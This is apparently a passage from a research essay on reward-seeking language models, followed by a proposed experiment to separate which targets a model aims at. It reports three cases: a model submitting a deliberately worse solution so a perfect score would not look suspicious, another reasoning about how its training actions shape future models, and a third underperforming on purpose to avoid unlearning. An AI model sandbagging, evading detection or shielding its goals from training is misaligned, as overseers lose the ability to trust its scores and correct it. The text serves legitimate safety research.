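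Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos, in one case, obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. A model that aimed only at the highest recorded score, and expected no penalty, would have submitted the correct answers. This behaviour fits a model that expects checks to affect its score, but it also fits one that avoids getting caught for other reasons.

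The clearest example of reasoning about training itself comes from the language model GLM-5.3. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that it occasionally considered how its actions would shape later models, which they call update-aware reasoning. They found this while reading transcripts of standard tests, in environments that did not mention training, and had not tried to provoke it. In some cases the model reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when choosing what to do.

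A model aiming only at its score on the current episode would have no use for such reasoning, but a model would need it to preserve its present goals or influence. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting goals its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way, by behaving well in training and differently afterwards. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of extensive metagaming and reward-seeking during RL. If so, training that favours attention to the score can also produce models that consider more than the score. The evidence consists of selected transcripts, which show that the reasoning occurs but not how much it affects behaviour overall.

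### An experiment to separate the targets

To find out what a model aims at, researchers could control the history of its rewards as well as its beliefs about the present grader:

1. Train an open-weight model on coding tasks, first with a reward for style A and then with a reward for style B. In both rounds, give 0.6 for a compromise style, as for Middle.
2. Freeze the result and train copies of it on documents that describe this history and add that a new grader, which rewards style C, now scores these tasks.
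3. Give a second set of copies the same documents with C replaced by another unused style, D, to cancel any general liking for C.
4. In some copies, add documents about a fault in the scoring software, which gives extra marks to any program that contains a certain comment.
5. In others, add that the developers will withdraw any model that exploits the fault.

| Aim | New grader only | With the fault | With the fault and the threat of withdrawal |
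|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A | A | A | A |
| Reward for B | B | B | B |
| Average of the training rewards | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise |
| Active function | C | C | C |
| Recorded score on this episode | C | Exploits the fault | Exploits the fault |
| Influence after release | C | Exploits the fault | C |

Another copy could learn that C is the newest grader but that the old grader for A still scores these tasks. A model that aims at the newest grader would write in style C, and one that aims at the active grader would switch to A. A model that chose A or B in every condition could be following either a goal or a habit, so it would also need a task in which the usual way of producing that style no longer works.

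The documents could fail to produce the intended beliefs. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes a test of whether the model Kimi K2.5 would underperform on purpose after being taught that it would be made to unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. It underperformed, but sometimes because it believed that the unlearning had already happened and that it was no longer smart enough to do well. In other trials, models could state the grader's preference when asked but did not think of it during a hard task. Each copy therefore needs to be tested for whether it recalls the facts while working. Comparing its answers with the original model's on a wide range of unrelated prompts would show whether the documents had changed anything else.

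The same set-up can test the selection argument. Researchers would train some models under one reward and others under ten successive rewards, for the same total number of steps. Half of the ten-reward models would see a notice in the prompt whenever the grader changed. Each condition would need several runs with different random starting points. If revisions favour aiming at the score because doing so keeps earning high reward, the grader gap should grow most in the models that see the notices. If it grows just as much without them, either the models learned about the grader some other way, or something other than the advantage of tracking it caused the growth.
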